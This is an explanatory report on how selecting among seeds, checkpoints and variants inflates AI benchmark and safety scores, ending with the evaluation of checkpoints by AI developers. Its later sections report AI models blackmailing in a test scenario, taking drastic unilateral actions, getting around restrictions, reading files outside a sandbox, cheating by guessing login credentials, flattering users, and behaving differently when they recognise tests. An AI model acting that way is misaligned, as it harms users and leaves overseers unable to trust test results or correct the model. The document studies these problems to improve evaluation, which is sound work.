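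The formula also predicts that the best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows. A rate that was ideal for 120 billion tokens would be about 65 percent too high for 500 billion. Wu's team found instead that short tests favor low learning rates, but they studied how soon to lower the rate within a run, while Zhou and colleagues studied the best constant rate for runs of different lengths. Zhou's team also used a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps, which may have made high rates look worse in long runs, as Topollai and Choromanska found. A short search can therefore pick a rate that is too high or too low, depending on which settings it holds fixed.

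Some small-scale gains shrink or disappear for other reasons. The best optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested were up to 1.4 times as fast as the standard one on their smallest language models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one type of change to the learning rate schedule improved all 15 runs of one training recipe, but only one of eight runs of a second recipe that already lowered the rate to zero. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP worked well for wider image classifiers but not for a much deeper one.

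### Robust and fragile winners

A configuration is robust if it still works well after a small change in its settings, and fragile if it doesn't. Which kind a search finds depends partly on the size of the search. Suppose 20 percent of configurations form a broad region with 70 percent accuracy, and another 1 percent form a narrow region with 72 percent accuracy. A random search with 16 tries has a 15 percent chance of hitting the narrow region. With 200 tries, the chance is 87 percent. A small random search will therefore usually return a robust configuration, while a large one will usually return a fragile configuration.

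*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that in comparisons of optimizers, random search may exaggerate the disadvantage of one that needs careful tuning, because the search wastes many tries on bad settings. A method such as Hyperband can make the same optimizer look better.

Setting a hyperparameter slightly wrong can do more harm in one direction than the other. *μpscaling small models* (2026) enlarged trained language models by copying their weights and adding noise. Results worsened quickly when the noise was slightly too high, but only a little when it was far too low. Developers who know which direction is safer can choose a value slightly to that side of the apparent best.

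High learning rates can cause instability that short runs don't reveal. Janati and colleagues used successive halving on eight configurations of a model with 10 million weights. The two finalists differed by 0.000026 in validation loss, about as much as the loss changed when the researchers evaluated the same weights twice. The winner got worse as training continued. After their first long runs became unstable, the researchers restarted both finalists from the beginning.

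The losses of the two restarted runs stayed within 0.0005 of each other for most of the training, and the lead changed several times. The original winner's loss then rose sharply, while the other run remained stable for longer, and the researchers chose the other run. This is a single case with one restarted run for each finalist, but the search had clearly ranked one finalist above the other when they were effectively tied, and its score couldn't measure stability later in training.

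Retraining a winning configuration with a new seed also removes any benefit that came from the old seed. Suppose 16 configurations differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 1 point, seeds add independent variation of the same size, and the test is perfectly accurate. The best model will be about 2.5 points above average, but retraining its configuration with a new seed gives an expected lead of only 1.25 points. A team that uses the winning weights keeps the full 2.5 points, but the part that came from the seed won't carry over if the team reuses the settings on a larger model.

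The effect of the seed can be much larger than this. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek reasoning runs scored over 7 points below the other two, so a search that tried each configuration once could easily have drawn that run and rejected the configuration. Repeating only the few best configurations with several seeds and comparing their averages takes less compute than repeating every configuration.

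### Side effects outside the score

The clearest evidence of a side effect in language models is about how well they learn from later training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining schedules that lower the learning rate with one that keeps it constant after warmup. They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates. The table shows the constant schedule's average benchmark score relative to the best of six decaying schedules at the same stage.

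| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

A developer who chose by the pretraining score would have rejected the schedule that did best after fine-tuning. The 0.3-point lead could easily be noise, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers added mid-training. At 8 billion weights, the schedule that scored highest after mid-training was 2.5 points behind the constant schedule after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues found that decaying schedules led to sharper minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss more. They suggest that this sharpness makes the models harder to adapt.

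Hyperparameters can also affect safety. In GPT-4o, a lower learning rate reduced emergent misalignment with almost no loss of task skill. In a search that scored only task skill, the two settings would have scored about the same, and the less safe one might have been picked because of noise.

Evidence on fairness and robustness comes from smaller systems. The compression level of Ginjala's speech models affected how unequal their errors were by age and gender, so a developer who tuned it for average accuracy would also have changed that inequality. Dushatskiy's image classifiers had poor robustness when they were selected only for accuracy.

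### Searching for several qualities at once

Dushatskiy's team used multi-objective search within a population. This kind of search keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on every quality, a set called the Pareto front. Developers can then see how much accuracy they would have to give up for fairer or more robust behavior, instead of fixing the trade-off in advance.

Noise can make this choice look more meaningful than it is. If 16 candidates are equally good and their scores on two measures differ only by independent noise, the Pareto front will still contain 3.4 candidates on average. These candidates will appear to offer different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but retesting would show no consistent difference between them. Developers should therefore measure the front again on new data before choosing from it.

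Developers can select for a second quality without losing accuracy if several models are equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that reach their predictions in different ways from models that give different predictions for the same people. In the second case, two lending models could both be right 80 percent of the time but reject different applicants, and one might reject far more people from a minority group.

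*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to look for fairer models. It reasons that unless a model is already as accurate as possible, other models exist with similar accuracy but different predictions, and a company is unlikely to have found the least discriminatory one by luck. Finding the fairest model is difficult, but the paper considers it almost certain that some effort would produce one less discriminatory than the company's first choice. It places the duty on companies because they control the training process, while someone suing them would have to find an alternative without that control.

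The main statistical objection is that the improvement may not hold up on new data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes earlier researchers' warning that requiring companies to report fairness gains on training data could encourage "D-hacking", in which a company finds a model that looks fair only on that data.

The winner's curse can produce the same result without any intent to deceive. Suppose 16 equally accurate lending models all approve 5 percentage points fewer applicants from one group than from another. The company measures this gap on 500 applicants from each group, with approval rates near 50 percent, so the standard error of each measured gap is about 3.2 points. If half of the error variance is common to all models because they are tested on the same applicants, the smallest measured gap will be about 1 point, even though that model's true gap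 is 5 points.

The company can check by measuring the chosen model's gap on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it. With 500 new applicants from each group, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so confirming a reduction from 5 points to 1 would take several thousand applicants. The objection is therefore a reason to use larger tests, not to stop searching, because models with equal accuracy can really differ in fairness, as Ginjala's speech models did.

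## Audits of published scores

Auditors can rerun a released model or give it new questions, but they rarely see the checkpoints and seeds that the developers rejected. If a score drops, the cause may be a lucky checkpoint, but it may also be different hardware, a different prompt or harder questions. Audits are therefore better at testing whether a result holds up than at measuring how much selection inflated it.

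### What papers disclose

Readers can correct a score for the winner's curse only if they know how many seeds, checkpoints and settings the developers tried. Many papers don't report this. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) surveys 85 articles from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, that mention both random seeds and neural networks. It classifies 48 of them as using seeds in a risky way. Half of these used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared models using only the variation between seeds, which leaves out the effect of other choices, such as hyperparameters. The survey excludes articles that never mention seeds, so practice across the field may have been worse.

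Researchers usually train only once because repeated runs take too much compute. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on pretraining, uses one seed per configuration, spends the saved compute on tuning hyperparameters, and notes that related papers do the same. It cites a similar study in which the validation loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. At that level of noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

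Most reinforcement learning teams could not run enough seeds to confirm a typical gain. To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods with 80 percent probability, a team needs about 2(2.8σ/Δ)² seeds per method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* gives a requirement of 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain, which corresponds to a σ of about 5 points. It warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run as σ, because that measures something else.

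*Budget Internalization* (2026) discloses more than most papers. It repeats six reinforcement learning experiments with three seeds each and reports results for both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the final one. The main finding held for both checkpoints in all 18 runs, so readers can rule out checkpoint selection as the cause of the finding.

Selection can also happen across a field. Picard points out that competing teams with similar methods may together be searching for lucky seeds without knowing it. Even if every team trains once and reports its result honestly, the record score may belong to the luckiest team.

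### Retesting gains in mathematical reasoning

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models trained to reason about mathematics. It first measured the noise from evaluation alone by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling tokens. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40.

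The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed 9.1 points. The larger figures are probably ranges. In the paper's final results, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly 3 to 7 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a developer who evaluates one model ten times and reports the best result will overstate its mean score by 7.7 points on average. Retraining the models would add variation that these tests didn't measure.

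Developers had handled this noise differently. Of the 21 reasoning models in the paper's survey, 12 had published scores averaged over at least 16 evaluations, five had scores averaged over four or five, three had scores from a single evaluation, and one had no reported number of evaluations. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's AIME'24 score differing by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

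Hochlehnert's team then tested the models under standard conditions, averaging scores over ten evaluations on the smallest tests and three on the others. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and for seven models that other teams made from it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
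| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 53.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 51.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 53.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 54.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the Open-RS models and found no significant improvement, although the developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across tests. They suspected II-Thought and FastCuRL of overfitting to AIME'24, because both models gained less on the newer AIME'25.

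The evidence for overfitting is weak. FastCuRL's lead over the starting model fell from 7.6 points to 4.7, a drop of less than one problem on a 30-problem test. Averaging many evaluations reduces the noise from random token sampling, but the result still depends on which 30 problems are on the test. On OlympiadBench, where scores varied much less between evaluations, FastCuRL led by 4.1 points, so part of its gain is probably real.

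Other gains held up better. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, from 64.3 to 79.4 percent in the best case, compared with 82.9 percent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on worked examples also produced lasting gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5 percent on AIME'24 and 26.0 percent on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 percent for the model it started from.

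The retest can't show why the other gains disappeared. The developers may have picked lucky checkpoints, but they also used different software, hardware and answer limits.

Some newer papers audit their own results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who saw large differences between seeds, report that the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5 percent on their Greek test, slightly below the original model's 77.2 percent. The lack of improvement is more convincing because choosing the best of 15 should have favored fine-tuning. A broader 2026 audit, cited by Hu and Tang, found that validity controls were commonly missing from the 41 papers it covered.

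### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of testing many variants and publishing one comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the time, and an 11-point lead corresponds to about 52 percent.

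Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made each one. From the answers, they identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. They also found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong and 14 other models couldn't be identified. The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

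The researchers never saw the scores of the rejected variants, so they had to estimate the benefit of testing several variants by simulation. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 21 points, so this gap is about what chance would produce. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and that gap is more likely to include a real difference.

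LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new users vote. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that LMArena's testing policy has been public since March 2024. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. It argues that the simulation also combines the effect of finding a variant that users really prefer, which is a proper use of a leaderboard, with the effect of picking one that had a lucky score.

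LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high. With fewer votes, the inflation would be larger. If scores were as noisy as those of Cohere's identical copies, the highest of 27 would be about 21 points too high. Both estimates are well below 100 points, but either is enough to move a model past several close competitors.

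If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 votes after its release. If the score also includes 3,000 votes from before the release, about 60 percent of the inflation from selecting the best variant would remain after 2,000 new votes. Calculating the score from only the new votes would remove that inflation.

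Collecting new votes can't correct for a model's specialization for the leaderboard. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was customized for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released version separately. Users may really have preferred the customized version, but its score was weak evidence about the released one.

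Singh and colleagues tested a related risk by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate against a Llama model on 500 Arena-style prompts from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena replied that the 500 prompts are a fixed set graded by an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a model can improve at Arena-style questions without gaining broader knowledge.

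### ImageNet and Kaggle: years of reuse

Older benchmarks remained surprisingly reliable despite heavy reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections used to compare models for almost a decade. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labeling procedures as closely as they could.

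Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, later improvements should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones.

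Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels, and varied only how many human labelers had to agree on an image. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original score to 2.1 points above it. They can't rule out that reuse of the old test inflated all the old scores by a similar amount, since that would leave the ranking of models unchanged.

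Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test because it divides each competition's test data into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the public leaderboard ranks participants by their highest public score, which favors lucky submissions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data causes overfitting.

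In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The scores mostly agreed. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the gaps among the top 10 percent of submissions were at most about 1 point. Some of these gaps were larger than chance would explain, so mild overfitting may have occurred. The competitions with large gaps usually had other problems, such as a public test set of 90 examples or data from only seven people.

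Test size explains much of the contrast with the reasoning audit. The table shows how much luck would raise the top score among 16 equally good models if their errors were independent.

| Test | Questions | Assumed accuracy | Standard error (points) | Inflation of the best of 16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, one evaluation | 30 | 30% | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| A test of the minimum size suggested by Roelofs | 10,000 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
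| Largest accuracy competition on Kaggle | 249,344 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Recht and colleagues found that models shared many errors on CIFAR-10, which reduces the inflation further. They also suggest that researchers may have protected the benchmarks by counting only clear improvements, as the Ladder algorithm does. The number of classes may also matter, as Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many.

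The models in the ImageNet comparison also covered a much wider range of accuracy, from 21 to 83 percent on the original test, so a point or two of inflation could reorder only models with similar scores. The leading model still fell to third place on the new test, while one that had trailed it by 0.4 points rose from fourth to first.

### When inflation changes a ranking

Inflation changes a ranking when it differs between models by more than the true gap between them. If two developers each publish the best of 27 equally good variants, and their scores are equally noisy, the inflation cancels on average, but it doesn't cancel if only one of them does this.

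Suppose model A is truly 5 points worse than model B on Chatbot Arena, and each score is based on 3,000 votes. If each developer tests one variant, A ranks higher about 29 percent of the time. If A's developer instead tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that rises to 86 percent. This kind of selection would almost never reverse a 50-point gap.

Small tests make close rankings unreliable even without private variants. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search engines, found that the top entry on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average when researchers repeatedly resampled 45 private ones. With so few private queries, the drop could be due to noise as easily as overfitting. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported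 about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a competition entry and compares how the team's changes affected scores on a public set of 103 images and on the private set. Public gains above about 0.01 on the competition's scale tended to carry over to the private set, while smaller ones often didn't. The noise was about 0.005 to 0.008, so a public gain of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70 percent chance of being in the right direction, even before accounting for the team having kept changes because they scored well.

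## What AI developers report about choosing checkpoints

Developers have access to rejected checkpoints that auditors can't see. Companies that keep their weights private describe testing many checkpoints, but they seldom explain how they picked the one they released. Teams that publish their weights more often state a rule for choosing a checkpoint. Release decisions also involve safeguards, security and other matters.

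### Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests for dangerous capabilities on several snapshots of each model. Some snapshots had broad safety training, and others were "helpful-only" versions without it, which show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic also tested the release candidates, and it generally repeated every test on every snapshot.

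Some of Anthropic's snapshots did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic put the scores from all the snapshots into a report for the executives who decided how strong the safeguards had to be.

When a company trying to rule out a dangerous capability relies on the highest score among several snapshots, the winner's curse adds a margin of safety. If six snapshots are equally capable and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. But if the company picked the snapshot with the fewest harmful answers, the same effect would make the model look safer than it is.

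Luck in choosing a snapshot would have little effect on scores from the simplest safety tests. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43 percent of clearly harmful requests, with a margin of error of 0.30 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, the best of ten equally safe snapshots would score at most about 0.24 points too high. A bigger concern is that developers may have adjusted the model until it did well on these particular tests.

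Anthropic doesn't explain in its account of the snapshots how it chose the final one. It reports that its experts tested the models throughout fine-tuning and promptly passed their findings to the fine-tuning team, which used them to improve later versions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, has a shorter description. Anthropic took snapshots at various points in training, tested them throughout post-training, and mostly reports results for the final one. That description also gives no selection rule. Anthropic released the next version in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the introductory section of that version's card and those of earlier cards.

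For the alignment tests in the 5.1 card, Anthropic generally avoided the prompts, tools and detailed scenarios that it used in training. This makes it less likely that the model had learned the right answers to the tests, but it doesn't rule out selection, because a developer can choose between snapshots using a test that never appeared in training.

Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to tasks outside training. The company checked all the tasks of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future runs. This helps later models but doesn't change weights that have already been trained.

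Choosing another snapshot is also a poor way to fix very rare behavior. Fable 5.1 got around restrictions to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored internal completions, and some of these cases involved a near-final snapshot. An outside partner tested the final snapshot and a near-final one. In one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same.

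If one snapshot misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 completions and another in 2 of every 10,000, developers would need about 235,000 completions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of investigations.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, gives results for both a near-final checkpoint and the released one. OpenAI described the later changes as small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that earlier tests for dangerous capabilities still applied. The 150-model experiment partly supports applying earlier safety results to a later checkpoint, since models from one pretraining run had nearly the same weak spots. But their overall failure rates varied, so a developer can't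 assume that a near-final checkpoint and the released one refuse equally often.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and it began withdrawing the update within days. The company later explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

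OpenAI thought that changes to the training rewards, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably caused the flattery. Selection did not create it, but the trial could not correct for it, because the company had also trained the model partly to win users' approval.

Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 2.5 describe two sets of safety tests. The development team runs one set during training and uses the results to improve the model. A group outside that team runs the other set for review. This group shares broad findings with the developers but withholds the prompts to prevent overfitting.

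Withholding the prompts limits how much developers can learn from each failure, much as the Ladder algorithm does on a public leaderboard. But if several candidates go through the same review, one may still pass by luck. To judge how much luck mattered, readers would need to know how many candidates the group tested and what the development team changed between attempts.

### Rules that open developers publish

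The Allen Institute for AI avoids some choices between seeds for its open Olmo models by averaging the weights from several runs. For Olmo 2's model with 7 billion weights, it ran mid-training three times on 50 billion tokens, each time in a different order, and averaged the three runs. For the 13-billion-weight model, it averaged three runs on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. For Olmo 3's largest model, it averaged the two parallel mid-training runs.

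Averaging every run avoids the winner's curse, but developers still have to test the averaged model. The Olmo developers also published the weights from the separate runs, so outsiders can check whether averaging improved a skill or changed a safety trait. Outsiders can't do this when a company releases only the final model.

Other papers from open teams, such as Tulu 3, PragReST and Paritok-4B, explain why the team kept a single run or checkpoint. The published rules mostly concern skill. Readers can use a stated rule to see which scores might be inflated, but not to learn whether the chosen model refuses requests, flatters users or recognizes tests more often than the rejected ones. That requires testing the rejected models for these behaviors too.

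### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a critic argued in an online discussion that the company's testing procedure weakened its evidence. Anthropic had run the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. The critic inferred that the company would continue training until a checkpoint passed enough tests, then release that checkpoint. Under such a rule, the released model is bound to pass most of the tests, so passing them is weak evidence that it is aligned.

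The critic described two kinds of misaligned model that could pass the tests. One recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well in order to be released. The other has no such plan but has learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests. It might also pass these particular tests by luck, while other models from the same training effort fail similar ones. A remedy would be to hold some tests back and use them rarely, ideally once, when all other work is finished.

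A co-author of the card replied that this was not a good description of the process. The assessment relied mostly on adaptive search, in which people and programs keep looking for new inputs that make the model misbehave. For example, it did not use a fixed set of questions to find that the model sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative.

Anthropic also left some problems largely alone. In one test scenario, the model resorted to blackmail. The co-author explained that the company had tried only general measures to make the model less malicious, because nobody understood why it chose blackmail and training it on examples that closely resembled the test would have been too narrow a fix. The co-author first wrote that the company had not tried to reduce the drastic actions either, then corrected this to say that it had done some mitigation, which was probably not very effective.

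These examples are good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism. A company that kept going until its model passed every alignment test would not have released one that still blackmailed people in its tests. But the examples don't settle how much we can learn from the tests Anthropic acted on. The co-author agreed that training models to refuse harmful requests fitted the critic's description, and considered such cases mundane.

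He also granted that developers could overfit to adaptive search. If they kept changing a model until their best search methods no longer found misbehavior, they might end up with a model that is good at escaping those methods. This should take longer than overfitting to a fixed list of questions, because the search can adapt as the model changes. He thought Anthropic hadn't done much of this with Claude Opus 4.

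The critic and the co-author also disagreed about the assessment's purpose. The critic doubted that it would have stopped the release of a misaligned model. The co-author answered that it was never meant as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 would rest mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried. That makes the critic's point less urgent for this release, but the same argument would not apply to a model that could cause a catastrophe.

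Another co-author came closest to stating a selection rule, saying that the company had continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. It gave less weight to tests whose results it had used heavily in training, though it had not held any test out completely until the end. Because this rule depends on judgment, an outsider can't use it to calculate how likely a flawed model would be to pass.

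The same co-author argued that testing many snapshots can also provide evidence against deception, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, perhaps in an early version that was worse at hiding its aims. The strength of this argument depends on how often such slips occur. For example, a company might test ten snapshots and see no slip. If each snapshot of a deceptive model had an independent 30 percent chance of slipping, this result would reduce the odds that the model is deceptive by a factor of about 35. If the chance were 5 percent, it would reduce them by a factor of only about 1.7.

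Snapshots of one run are closely related, so the true factor would be smaller in both cases. The argument also works only if developers consider all the snapshots, including those they rejected. If they discard a snapshot after a slip and judge the next one only by its own clean record, they lose the evidence that made testing many snapshots useful.

### How often models recognize tests

Choosing checkpoints by their safety scores is less reliable when models recognize the tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had this problem with early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the group found so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

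Later models have tended to show more awareness of being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic examines their internal activity as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice.

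The table compares these results with two others, including a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal awareness that affected a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness that affected a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness that affected a choice | 36% |
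| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness that affected a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, alignment tasks in training | Mentioning a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned | About 5% |

The 43 and 96 percent figures are compatible, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and then behave as it would have anyway. The two groups of testers also used different scenarios, and AISI tested a pre-release version, which may differ from the final one. The 96 percent figure also doesn't mean that the model could tell tests from real use, since a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 percent.

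A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for checkpoint selection to the extent that it changes the model's behavior. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2, including whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse. A small effect would do little harm to the test results, even if awareness is high. But if the effect is large, developers who compare checkpoints by their safety scores may mostly be comparing how well each one recognizes the test.

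Experiments on internal activity can help measure that effect. Anthropic tried inhibiting Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being evaluated. If developers ran such an experiment on every candidate, they could choose by how each model behaves when it is less aware of the test. But the measurement would then be part of the selection process, and candidates whose awareness it missed would have an advantage.

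Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

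### Does selection or training cause it?

Training could produce evaluation awareness by making a model more capable, and so better at noticing that a scenario is artificial, or by giving it long practice on graded tasks during reinforcement learning. Selection could add to this if aware models get better safety scores and developers keep them for that reason. It could also favor models that want to be deployed and behave well in tests so that they will be. The published figures don't separate these causes because they describe only the models that developers kept.

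The best evidence about training comes from the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic used another model to search reinforcement learning transcripts for grader awareness, which is when a model reasons about how its work will be graded. Anthropic excluded cases where the prompt mentioned a grader. Mythos 5.1 already reasoned about a grader in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning.

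Episode length changed during training, and long episodes contained more grader awareness, so Anthropic divided episodes into four groups by length (long or short) and task (coding or other). Within each group, the rate of grader awareness stayed roughly constant throughout reinforcement learning. On matched coding tasks, the rate was also similar to that of Claude Opus 5.

This suggests that most of the habit came from earlier stages of training, or from whatever the company did to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. And if all the checkpoints of that run mention graders about equally often, choosing among them can't change the rate much. But this evidence covers what the model wrote during training tasks, while the safety concern is mainly about what it recognizes in alignment tests, perhaps without saying so.

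Internal awareness rose by 8 percentage points from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. Suppose the candidates for Mythos 5.2 averaged 35 percent, the same as Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic kept the best scorer of ten independent ones. If awareness correlated at 0.5 with the selection score, its standard deviation among the candidates would have to be roughly 10 points for selection to explain the increase. Even with a perfect correlation, it would have to be about 5 points.

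Variation that large seems unlikely among late checkpoints of one run but is possible among runs with different seeds or training recipes. Selection could also happen in smaller steps, at several stages of one model's development or from one model to the next. If developers prefer recipes that produced good safety scores in the past, any awareness they selected for earlier may carry over, and it will then look like an effect of training.

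A developer could measure the effect of selection directly by testing the awareness of all the candidates from one stage, including the rejected ones, on scenarios that had played no part in the choice. Their average score would show what training had produced, and the difference between that average and the chosen model's score would show what selection had added. A single choice would give a noisy result, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison over many choices.

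Outside testers sometimes get access to early versions of a model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would sabotage safety research. Estimating the effect of selection requires more than one snapshot. Anthropic is better placed to do this because it already had several snapshots of each model when it developed Claude Opus 4, and it ran nearly the same tests on all of them.
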